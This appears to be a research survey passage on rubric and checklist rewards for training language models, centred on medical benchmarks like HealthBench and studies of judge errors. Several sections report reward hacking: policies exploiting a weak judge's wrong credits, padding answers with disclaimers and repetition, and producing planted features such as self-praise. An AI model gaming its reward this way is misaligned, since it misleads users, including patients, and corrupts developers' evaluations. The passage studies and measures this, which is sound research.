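Sparrow's rules were the same for every conversation, but Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The model received the question and a reference answer, with instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria, each clear enough for a non-expert to check without looking anything up. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

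One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dose), but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because correcting too quickly is dangerous. Suppose a model does the arithmetic correctly but recommends giving all 780.

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Met? |
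|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full dose | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says that the base deficit calls for caution | 0.3 | No |
| Pitfall: "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection | 0.9 | Unclear |

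In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. Without the pitfall's 0.9 points, this answer gets 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls so that a good answer meets them, as in "The response avoids misinformation". But the pitfall in this example describes the fault itself. A judge that took it literally would mark it as met, raising the dangerous answer's reward to 0.49. An answer that did warn of the risk would lose 0.9 points.

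Wording errors like this could help explain why, in one of the researchers' experiments, the trained model scored 37.2 percent with or without the pitfalls in the rubrics. Their own explanation is that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can give the dangerous answer a 2 however good its arithmetic is. But the judge is again giving an overall rating, so a favorable impression can affect it in ways a formula would prevent. Implicit aggregation still gave the best results in these experiments.

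### HealthBench

The main test of the medical training was HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Models generated many of the conversations. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the criteria cover areas such as factual accuracy, following instructions, and telling people when to seek further care.

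Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, and a judge decides whether the answer meets it. If w is the number of points and z is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, the score for a conversation is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j \max(w_j, 0)}$$

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about allergies, and −8 for recommending a harmful drug. An answer that advises calling the ambulance and recommends the drug gets 2 of 15 possible points, or 13 percent. An answer that only recommends the drug gets a negative score. The formula is still compensatory, because enough good advice can outweigh a harmful recommendation.

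HealthBench normally uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. OpenAI compared its grades with physicians' grades on 34 criteria that many conversations share. It used macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies met and unmet criteria. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores .5 at best. GPT-4.1 scored .709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports .707 from a rerun on 3,000 cases. The comparison included every physician's grade, so no judge could reach 1 where physicians disagreed. The comparison doesn't measure how accurately GPT-4.1 applies the far more numerous criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations.

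Gunjal and colleagues instead used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge both during training and on HealthBench. The .709 figure therefore doesn't apply to their results, and a policy that learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would also score higher on the test.

### What the rubrics added

The policy, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question for GRPO to compare. Training with implicit aggregation raised the HealthBench score by up to 31 percent compared with training on a plain overall rating. A fixed rubric of four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) did worse than rubrics written for each question.

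Another experiment, with about 3,500 HealthBench questions, helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. The table shows scores on 1,000 other HealthBench questions.

| What the judge gives | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One rating with a rubric in view | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, so much of the difference between the weakest and strongest methods could come from having the right answer. Rubrics written by physicians did no better (34.8 percent) than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers.

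The choice of model to write the rubrics made little difference. In a similar experiment without reference answers, scores ranged only from 31.1 to 34.2 percent across six rubric writers. The policy reached 32.7 percent even when GPT-4o-mini both wrote the rubrics and applied them as the judge. The benefit of a rubric therefore doesn't depend on a stronger model supplying the knowledge.

One explanation is that the list makes the judge look for specific content. Another is that the policy learns to mention many separate points, which HealthBench's own checklists reward. Both are consistent with a higher HealthBench score, and later experiments found that similar gains masked losses.

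*Judging the Judges* (2026) repeated the method with another small model and five different judges. With the same rubrics, the choice of judge made about as much difference as the training itself. Several judges also led the policy to write much longer answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ordinary training produced answers that averaged 2,930 characters and scored .296, while training that adjusts fewer parameters produced answers that averaged 1,058 characters and scored .295. The longer answers scored almost no higher on the rubric, yet its specific criteria did not prevent the extra length.

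### Checklists for everyday requests

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied the idea to 130,000 requests people sent to chatbots. For each request, they collected answers of varying quality and prompted a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to list the ways an answer could fail. The model turned these into yes-or-no questions and gave each an importance score from 0 to 100.

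The same large model then scored two answers from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It rated each answer on each question 25 times from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Where a program could check a requirement, such as the use of a particular word, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They treated the answer with the higher weighted sum of scores as the better one. They kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one question, and trained the smaller model on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

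One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. When the judge was asked for an overall score, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program that checked for Spanish passed both responses.

The table compares checklists with other training signals on five benchmarks. IFEval uses programs to check whether answers follow formatting instructions. FollowBench measures how often an answer satisfies every constraint in a request, and InFoBench measures the share of requirements met. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a model compares whole answers with those of a reference model. The Arena-Hard figures are corrected for style and the AlpacaEval figures for length.

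| Training signal | IFEval (strict) | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, overall score | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Same judge, checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

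Using a checklist instead of an overall score from the same judge helped on all five benchmarks, which is good evidence for splitting the judgment into parts. The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that checklists are better than reward models. Checklists did better on the three benchmarks that list or check specific requirements, but the Skywork reward model did better on the two that compare whole answers. Skywork and the models that judge those two benchmarks may favor the same kinds of answer, or the checklists may leave out qualities that matter, but we can't tell which from the benchmark scores.

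Checklist training raised the strict IFEval score by only 0.1 points over the starting model, which is probably noise, judging by the researchers' remarks about variation on that benchmark. Its advantage on this benchmark was that it avoided the losses caused by the other signals.

The pairs came from the model before training and stayed fixed, so the policy had little opportunity to search for weaknesses in the judge. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers responded by adding a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone. This requirement calls for the kind of broad judgment that checklists were supposed to replace.

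### Accurate judges and useful rewards

The checklist scores were also less accurate than the reward models at identifying the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, they were correct in 88.5 percent of reasoning cases and 71.4 percent of safety cases, compared with 97.3 and 90.5 percent for ArmoRM. Yet training on the checklist scores produced a model that followed instructions better. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) likewise found that a rubric-based judge with more accurate preferences didn't necessarily train a better policy. Accuracy on existing answers is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a reward will train a model, even without considering reward hacking.

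A rubric can also make the judge less accurate. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested this on pairs in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. Two small models judged 300 pairs with and without rubrics they had written themselves, and GPT-5 then sorted the rubrics by quality.

| Rubric | Tulu 3, correct choices | Qwen3, correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
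| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A typical self-written rubric made almost no difference. Good rubrics helped the judges avoid being swayed by style, while poor ones pushed them toward the wrong answer. This contrast probably exaggerates how much a developer could gain by selecting rubrics, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one.

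Kawabata and Sugawara then trained a judge to decide whether a rubric was helpful and to ignore it if not. Policies trained on this judge's preferences had higher length-corrected AlpacaEval scores than policies trained on the preferences of a similar judge that never used rubrics. The scores were 25.0 versus 19.0 for Tulu 3, and 40.9 versus 38.2 for Qwen3.

### Rubric rewards in the developers' own reports

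The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a trained reward model for tasks without a definite answer, such as creative writing. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek had dropped reward models that only output a number. For tasks that are hard to verify, it now uses training data with rubrics and a judge that reasons in words before scoring. The policy itself acts as this judge, and training improves both its judging and its answers. The report calls the scoring "highly robust", but a model that judges its own answers may well miss the mistakes it tends to make.

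*GLM-5* (2026) describes a looser version of this approach. Its developers divided general training into basic correctness, emotional intelligence, and quality on the specific task. They combined programmed rules with two kinds of reward model, and used human-written answers to guide the style.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) trains one model to write rubrics, using thousands of examples written by human experts, and another to apply them, using people's verdicts on answers. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses rubric rewards to train models that search for sources and write long reports, and argues that concrete criteria make scores less susceptible to a judge's biases.

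Rubrics are now used beyond small experiments, but a finished commercial model provides little evidence of how well they work, because its developers also changed many other things.

### Gains measured without a rubric

*Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on automatically written medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both supplied the rewards and graded the test. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench scores also came from the same judge that supplied their training rewards.

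Some evidence comes from stricter tests. Gunjal and colleagues also tested their method on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where a long answer or a persuasive tone doesn't raise the score. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) used expert rubrics to train GLM 4.6, a 355-billion-parameter model, on customer support tasks, then tested it on three outside benchmarks for AI agents. The table shows these results alongside others that don't depend on a rubric.

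| Model and reward | Test | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, rules and preferences | People choose between answers | Preferred 63% of the time | An earlier DeepMind model, GopherCite |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rubrics | Multiple-choice science questions | Up to 7% higher accuracy | Training on an overall score |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, checklists | Programs check formatting | 3.7 points higher | Training on an overall score |
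| Tulu 3 and Qwen3, self-written rubrics | A model compares whole answers | 6.0 and 2.7 points higher | Training on a judge without rubrics |
| GLM 4.6, expert rubrics | Agent benchmarks | 4.5 to 7.4 points higher | The model before training |

The three comparisons in the middle are the most informative about the defense, because both policies had similar training and differed mainly in the use of a rubric. The 7 percent for science questions is a relative gain, so a model that had answered 35 percent correctly would reach about 37.5. GLM 4.6 improved on tasks quite different from its training, such as managing computer systems, which is hard to explain as exploitation of a judge. But its results don't show that a rubric worked better than an overall score would have. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) similarly reports that a small model scored higher on four outside reasoning benchmarks than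 it had before training.

People's preference for Sparrow is the only result in the table that comes from human judgment. It can't be credited to the rules alone, because Sparrow also learned from overall preferences and the version in that comparison always showed its sources.

The other tests are hard to fool partly because they measure something simpler than the rubrics do. A multiple-choice question has one correct option, and a program can check whether an answer contains a required word. A rubric for medical advice has to cover long answers that may be mostly right but include something dangerous, and a better GPQA score doesn't show that such answers have become safer.

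## Judge errors and missing criteria in medical and science training

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an experiment on long medical and scientific answers. They trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one judge's rubric scores, then had three stronger judges not used in training assess its answers. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models, and covered 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions.

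For each subject, the researchers trained the policy once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, keeping everything else the same. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1 percent in both subjects.

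### Credits that the panel rejects

When the training judge's scores rise, the policy may be writing better answers or exploiting the judge's mistakes. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, and asked what share of them the panel rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate and measured it every 25 training steps on 300 test questions per subject:

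$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all test questions, and w is a criterion's weight. N_t is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier, and J_t is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. Here is a made-up example with one question.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, 25 steps ago | Training judge, now | Panel judges who accept it now |
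|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| States the correct dose | 5 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Warns against alcohol | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Lists side effects | 2 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The three newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10. The dose is the only one that all three panel judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 5 / 10, or 50 percent. Two judges also reject the advice about seeing a doctor, but the third accepts it, so it doesn't count as a wrong credit. Under a majority rule it would count, and the rate would be 70 percent.

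Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science.

A starting rate of 39 percent is consistent with the judge agreeing with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria. The untrained model's answers met only about 29 percent of the criteria by weight, so most of that agreement was on criteria the answers failed. Wrong credits made up 10.3 percent of all the judge's medical verdicts, which means that, roughly calculated, nearly a third of its credits were wrong before training began.

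The rate can also rise because real improvements run out. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. The HealthBench score followed a similar pattern, rising from 21.4 percent before training to 29.3 percent at step 200 and then falling to 27.7 percent at step 450, compared with 31.6 percent at that step under the strong judge. The later training with the weak judge therefore made the policy worse, but by this measure the policy was still better than before training, so the result doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking.

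The researchers trained each combination only once, so they can't estimate how much the results would vary between runs. But they repeated the weak-judge medical training with two larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, so the rise is unlikely to be an accident of one run or a weakness of small models.

### How far to trust the panel

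The panel consists of language models, so its rejections may also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, where 100 is perfect. Human experts agree with each other about as closely on *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, scoring 81.3.

The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, as high as the panel's members. When it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the experts might well agree with the training judge. Some of the 15 to 28 percent may therefore be the panel's mistakes, although requiring all three judges to agree should remove many of them.

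The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, four to six points below the strong one, so on a fixed set of answers it would look slightly worse but much cheaper. In training, however, it wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong judge.

The comparison with experts used other rubrics and answers from older models, not the trained policy's answers. If the policy learned to write sentences that mislead language models in general, the panel might accept them too. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found errors that several judges shared. On 50 items, four AI judges all approved answers more often than the stricter clinician did, by 14 to 32 percentage points, though the gap with the most lenient clinician was smaller. If the Scale AI panel is lenient in the same way, the true exploitation rates are higher than reported.

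### Three kinds of wrong credit

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. One medical criterion requires an answer to say that plasma, the liquid part of the blood, increases more than red cells do in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The sentences in the table are invented examples that a careless judge might accept.

| Kind of wrong credit | Share | Example | What is missing |
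|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red cells do in pregnancy." | The dilution |
| Content only implied | 34.6% | "A slightly low red cell count is often normal in pregnancy." | The explanation, which the judge fills in |
| Right topic without the required claim | 29.4% | "Blood volume rises by nearly half in pregnancy." | Any comparison of plasma with red cells |

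Every sentence in the table is true, so avoiding these mistakes depends on noticing that a required statement is absent, not on medical knowledge. The instructions required every judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, but overlooking a missing part was still the most common specific error, at 32.9 percent of the total.

The mix of errors hardly changed between judges, between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking rubrics is hard for language models in general. But GPT-5.4, which was on the panel, described each error, and a smaller version of it sorted the descriptions, so the two models' tendencies may have made the mix look more uniform than it was.

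### An error planted on purpose

It is hard to tell which of an ordinary judge's many weaknesses a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one known weakness at a time. They added 0.5 to an answer's score if it contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself, or a particular format. They measured quality by the same judge's score without the bonus.

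The researchers tested the four features on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to produce the feature while the score without the bonus leveled off or fell. On the instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the favored words at about step 116, the format at about step 301 and self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favored words had appeared slightly more often in successful answers than in others, and self-praise had appeared less often. A policy apparently begins to exploit a judge's weakness sooner when good answers already tend to trigger it.

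Some of these policies ended up clearly worse than a policy trained without a planted weakness. Training without one raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large, given that Wang and colleagues counted any ordinary score above 0.5 as a success, so natural biases may do less damage. But because the researchers controlled the bonus, the experiment is good evidence that a judge's bias can cause such a decline.

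### Judges with and without the rubric

A more accurate judge would prevent all these errors, but not the second failure that Mahmoud and colleagues found. They had the panel compare the untrained model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they did not.

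The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the contradiction can't be due to a weak judge. When they judged without the rubric, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
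| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A stronger training judge reduced the damage. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without a rubric.

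In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with the same policy model and rubric collection but a different training judge. With the same instructions as in the earlier study, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy in only 3.1 percent of medical comparisons and 38.6 percent of science comparisons. The medical answers averaged 9,195 characters, up from 2,432.

One of those answers was to someone who asked whether allergies cause coughing. The policy gave a reasonable reply, wished the person well and signed off as "Qwen". It then added a list of emergency symptoms, signed off again, explained allergies and coughing a second time, and kept adding lists of medicines. A judge that checks criteria one at a time has no basis for lowering the score, because the text still contains everything the criteria require.

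### Why rubrics reward additions

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics themselves encouraged this. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Presence criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 percent, and the model couldn't classify the rest. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was in safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without any gain in medical knowledge.

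Listing what an answer might omit is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. For the sodium bicarbonate question in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, an expert can write down the recommended dose, the formula and the reason for caution, but not every wrong dose, invented study and irrelevant paragraph that a model might produce.

A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" would cover every false statement, but it is hard to check. It is also all or nothing, so false statements after the first don't lower the score further. The untrained model already failed such criteria about 64 percent of the time.

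The weights make it worthwhile to risk correctness points to meet more criteria. With about 26 criteria per question, an average criterion carries 3.9 percent of the weight, while all the correctness criteria together carry 3.6 percent. A policy that meets one more average criterion but loses every correctness point still scores slightly higher.

The policy also has to answer without seeing the rubric. When the researchers gave the untrained model the medical rubric as instructions, the panel scored its answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. The model could already write most of the required content but lacked information about which content would earn points. A policy without that information can raise its score by mentioning everything the rubric might include, which is probably one reason the answers grew longer.

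For the same question at different stages of training, answers that met more presence criteria were longer (a correlation of .53) and contained more factual claims (.44) and more false claims (.20). The share of claims that were false had practically no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−.01). Longer answers therefore seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, though the extra errors can still harm a patient who acts on them.

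Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these correlations don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, and they suggest testing this by changing the weights. In a similar test, Ryu and colleagues had a language model raise the weights of the absence criteria and trained the policy again. Its win rate against the untrained model rose only from 3.1 to 8.5 percent on medical questions and fell from 7.1 to 6.3 percent on HealthBench.

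This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that the rubrics have the right criteria but the wrong weights. The rubrics may still lack the absence criteria they need, because a larger weight on "does not invent eligibility rules" would not penalize repetition. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that a weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Other researchers have tried remedies such as *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves a random part of the rubric out of each score.

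Rubrics that doctors write also emphasize presence criteria, though less strongly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that these criteria carry 76.1 percent of the weight in HealthBench. In the part of HealthBench that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 28,962 of 41,180 criteria described content to include.

The trained policy's overall rating without the rubric also fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues find this consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but that balance can't explain the smaller drop, because the policy had trained on RubricHub's criteria in both cases and these judges never saw the HealthBench rubric. A likelier reason is that the policy's answers to HealthBench questions grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

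### A signal for when to stop

Running three expensive judges throughout training costs a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

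where each ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Suppose the averages are −1.0 without the rubric and −0.7 with it. The gap is −0.3. If training raises the first figure to −0.85 and leaves the second alone, the gap is −0.15. The policy has become more likely to write, without help, what it would write if it could see the rubric.

The gap tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations between .91 and .97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score was useless for finding that point because it peaked at or near the end of every run. In the weak-judge medical run, the gap was closest to zero at step 250, where the policy scored 29.1 percent on HealthBench, compared with 27.7 percent at step 450.

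The researchers also checked whether the gap was closing because answers written with the rubric had become worse. In both weak-judge runs, however, the panel's score for those answers stayed high throughout training.

The method needs no outside judge, but it assumes that an answer written to satisfy the rubric is a good one. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training. By then, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The gap can reveal a judge's errors but not a missing criterion, because the instructions omit that criterion too.

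### Is a judge without the rubric the right standard?

Using an overall judgment to decide whether training with a rubric has failed may seem strange, because developers adopted rubrics to improve on overall judgments.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this objection. On 50 medical cases, GPT-4.1's rubric scores correlated .54 with two physicians' scores, while its overall ratings correlated only .26. This comparison gives the rubric scores an advantage, because the physicians used the same criteria. Yan and colleagues attribute part of the overall ratings' weaker correlation to a preference for long answers. In the Scale AI experiment, the judges without the rubric preferred the shorter answers, so a preference for length can't explain their verdict.

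Their instructions might, though. The judges saw a general rubric with the five qualities in the table above, not the question's own rubric. The instructions also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale counted false claims, giving 5 points for one or two and 3 for three or four, so a long answer would lose points even if its claims were as reliable as a short answer's. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but a judge that follows them will mark down the trained policy's answers.

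Ryu and colleagues found that such instructions can reverse the result. One of their policies, trained with a modified reward, wrote medical answers that averaged 6,748 characters. GPT-5.4 preferred this policy to the untrained model in 20.7 percent of comparisons when given Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, and in 88.6 percent when given instructions from another paper. Ryu and colleagues didn't report results under the second set of instructions for the policy trained on ordinary rubric scores, so we don't know whether that policy would still have lost.

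The answers clearly became longer and more repetitive, and there is fairly good evidence that they contained more false claims. It is less certain that they became worse overall, because that depends on how much completeness a reader would give up for brevity. A worried patient and a doctor preparing a treatment plan might choose differently.

Human experts would be a better standard than either kind of AI judge, but in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5 percent of the cases they graded. AI judges don't reliably match physicians' average scores. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scored answers to one set of diagnostic cases at 74 percent on average. Gemini's average was the same, but GPT-5's was 59 percent with the same rubric. Clearer wording may not help, since *Agreement Without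 Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics increased agreement among AI judges but not their agreement with people.

In a different field, human experts did prefer a model trained on rubrics. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, using criteria that another model had extracted from published papers. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared its plans with the original model's for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70 percent of comparisons and gave them an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's.

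Goel and colleagues' training differed from Scale AI's in ways that probably helped. They penalized any plan over 750 words, so the policy couldn't keep gaining by adding text. A plan also earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant part followed seven general guidelines, including one against overlooked flaws and one against unnecessary cost. After about step 120, the scores from the training judge kept rising while those from a stronger judge stalled, so they used the version from step 100.

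The experts still noticed some of the same side effects. They found the trained model's plans better at meeting the stated requirements in 77.1 percent of comparisons, but more feasible in only 36.4 percent and clearer to carry out in 43.7 percent. A panel of three AI judges using the same guidelines agreed with the experts only modestly (0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

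## Adding criterion scores or requiring them together

A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that success on one criterion can make up for failure on another. In 1970, the psychologist Einhorn questioned the usual assumption that people judge a thing with several qualities by adding those qualities up. He proposed two non-compensatory rules. A conjunctive rule requires an option to be good enough in every respect, while a disjunctive rule requires it to excel in only one. Both fitted some decisions better than a linear formula did.

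*Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) reports that linear formulas still described most judgments well. Einhorn found the conjunctive rule more suitable when accepting something bad has serious consequences, as it often does with medical advice.

### Two replies about a baby's fever

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever. A fever at that age needs urgent medical care, so a rubric gives 5 points for sending the parent to a doctor at once and 1 point for each of nine minor items, such as how to take the temperature and how to dress the baby. Reply A includes the referral and three minor items. Reply B includes all nine minor items but not the referral.

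| Rule | How it combines the ten verdicts | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adds the points and divides by 14 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Product | Multiplies the verdicts (1 for met, 0 for unmet) | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | Takes the lowest verdict | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum number | Gives 1 if at least eight criteria hold | 0 | 1 |
| Veto | Takes the weighted sum, but gives 0 without the referral | 0.57 | 0 |
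| Strict priority | Compares the referral first and uses minor items only to break ties | First | Second |

The more dangerous reply gets the higher total, and would keep it unless the referral were worth more than 6 points. The narrow margin still matters in training because GRPO rescales even small gaps within a group.

The product and the minimum give the same result when verdicts are yes-or-no, but they can differ when scores are graded. If an unmet criterion gets 0.2, the minimum is 0.2 for both replies, while the product is 0.2 for Reply B and 0.00006 for Reply A, which fails six criteria. So a product can also favor the dangerous reply, because it penalizes the number of failures regardless of their importance. A rule that requires a minimum number of criteria to be met has the same weakness. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* treats that rule as a middle case between Einhorn's two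 rules, one requiring all the criteria and the other requiring any one of them.

A veto and a strict priority order both put Reply A first, but they treat replies without the referral differently. A veto scores them all 0, so the policy can't learn which are better. Strict priority still ranks those with more minor items higher. With yes-or-no criteria, strict priority is a weighted sum with steep weights, such as 10 points for the referral, which would outrank all nine minor items together.

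A criterion's influence on the reward may not match the weight a developer assigns it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a judge's scores for met and unmet is wider on some criteria than on others. If a judge typically gives 0.9 for met and 0.1 for unmet on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, meeting the first raises the reward four times as much at the same weight. Converting the scores to yes or no removes this imbalance but produces many ties. Yazdani and colleagues instead treat the verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality and give more weight to criteria that better distinguish the current answers. In their statistical model, strong results on some criteria can still offset a failure on another.

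### Coverage rose and appropriateness fell

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether adding criterion scores together is itself harmful. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical rubrics from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged the model's answers on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on criteria that doctors wrote for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics in kind. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that doctors agreed on for many conversations, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

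| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Joint groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

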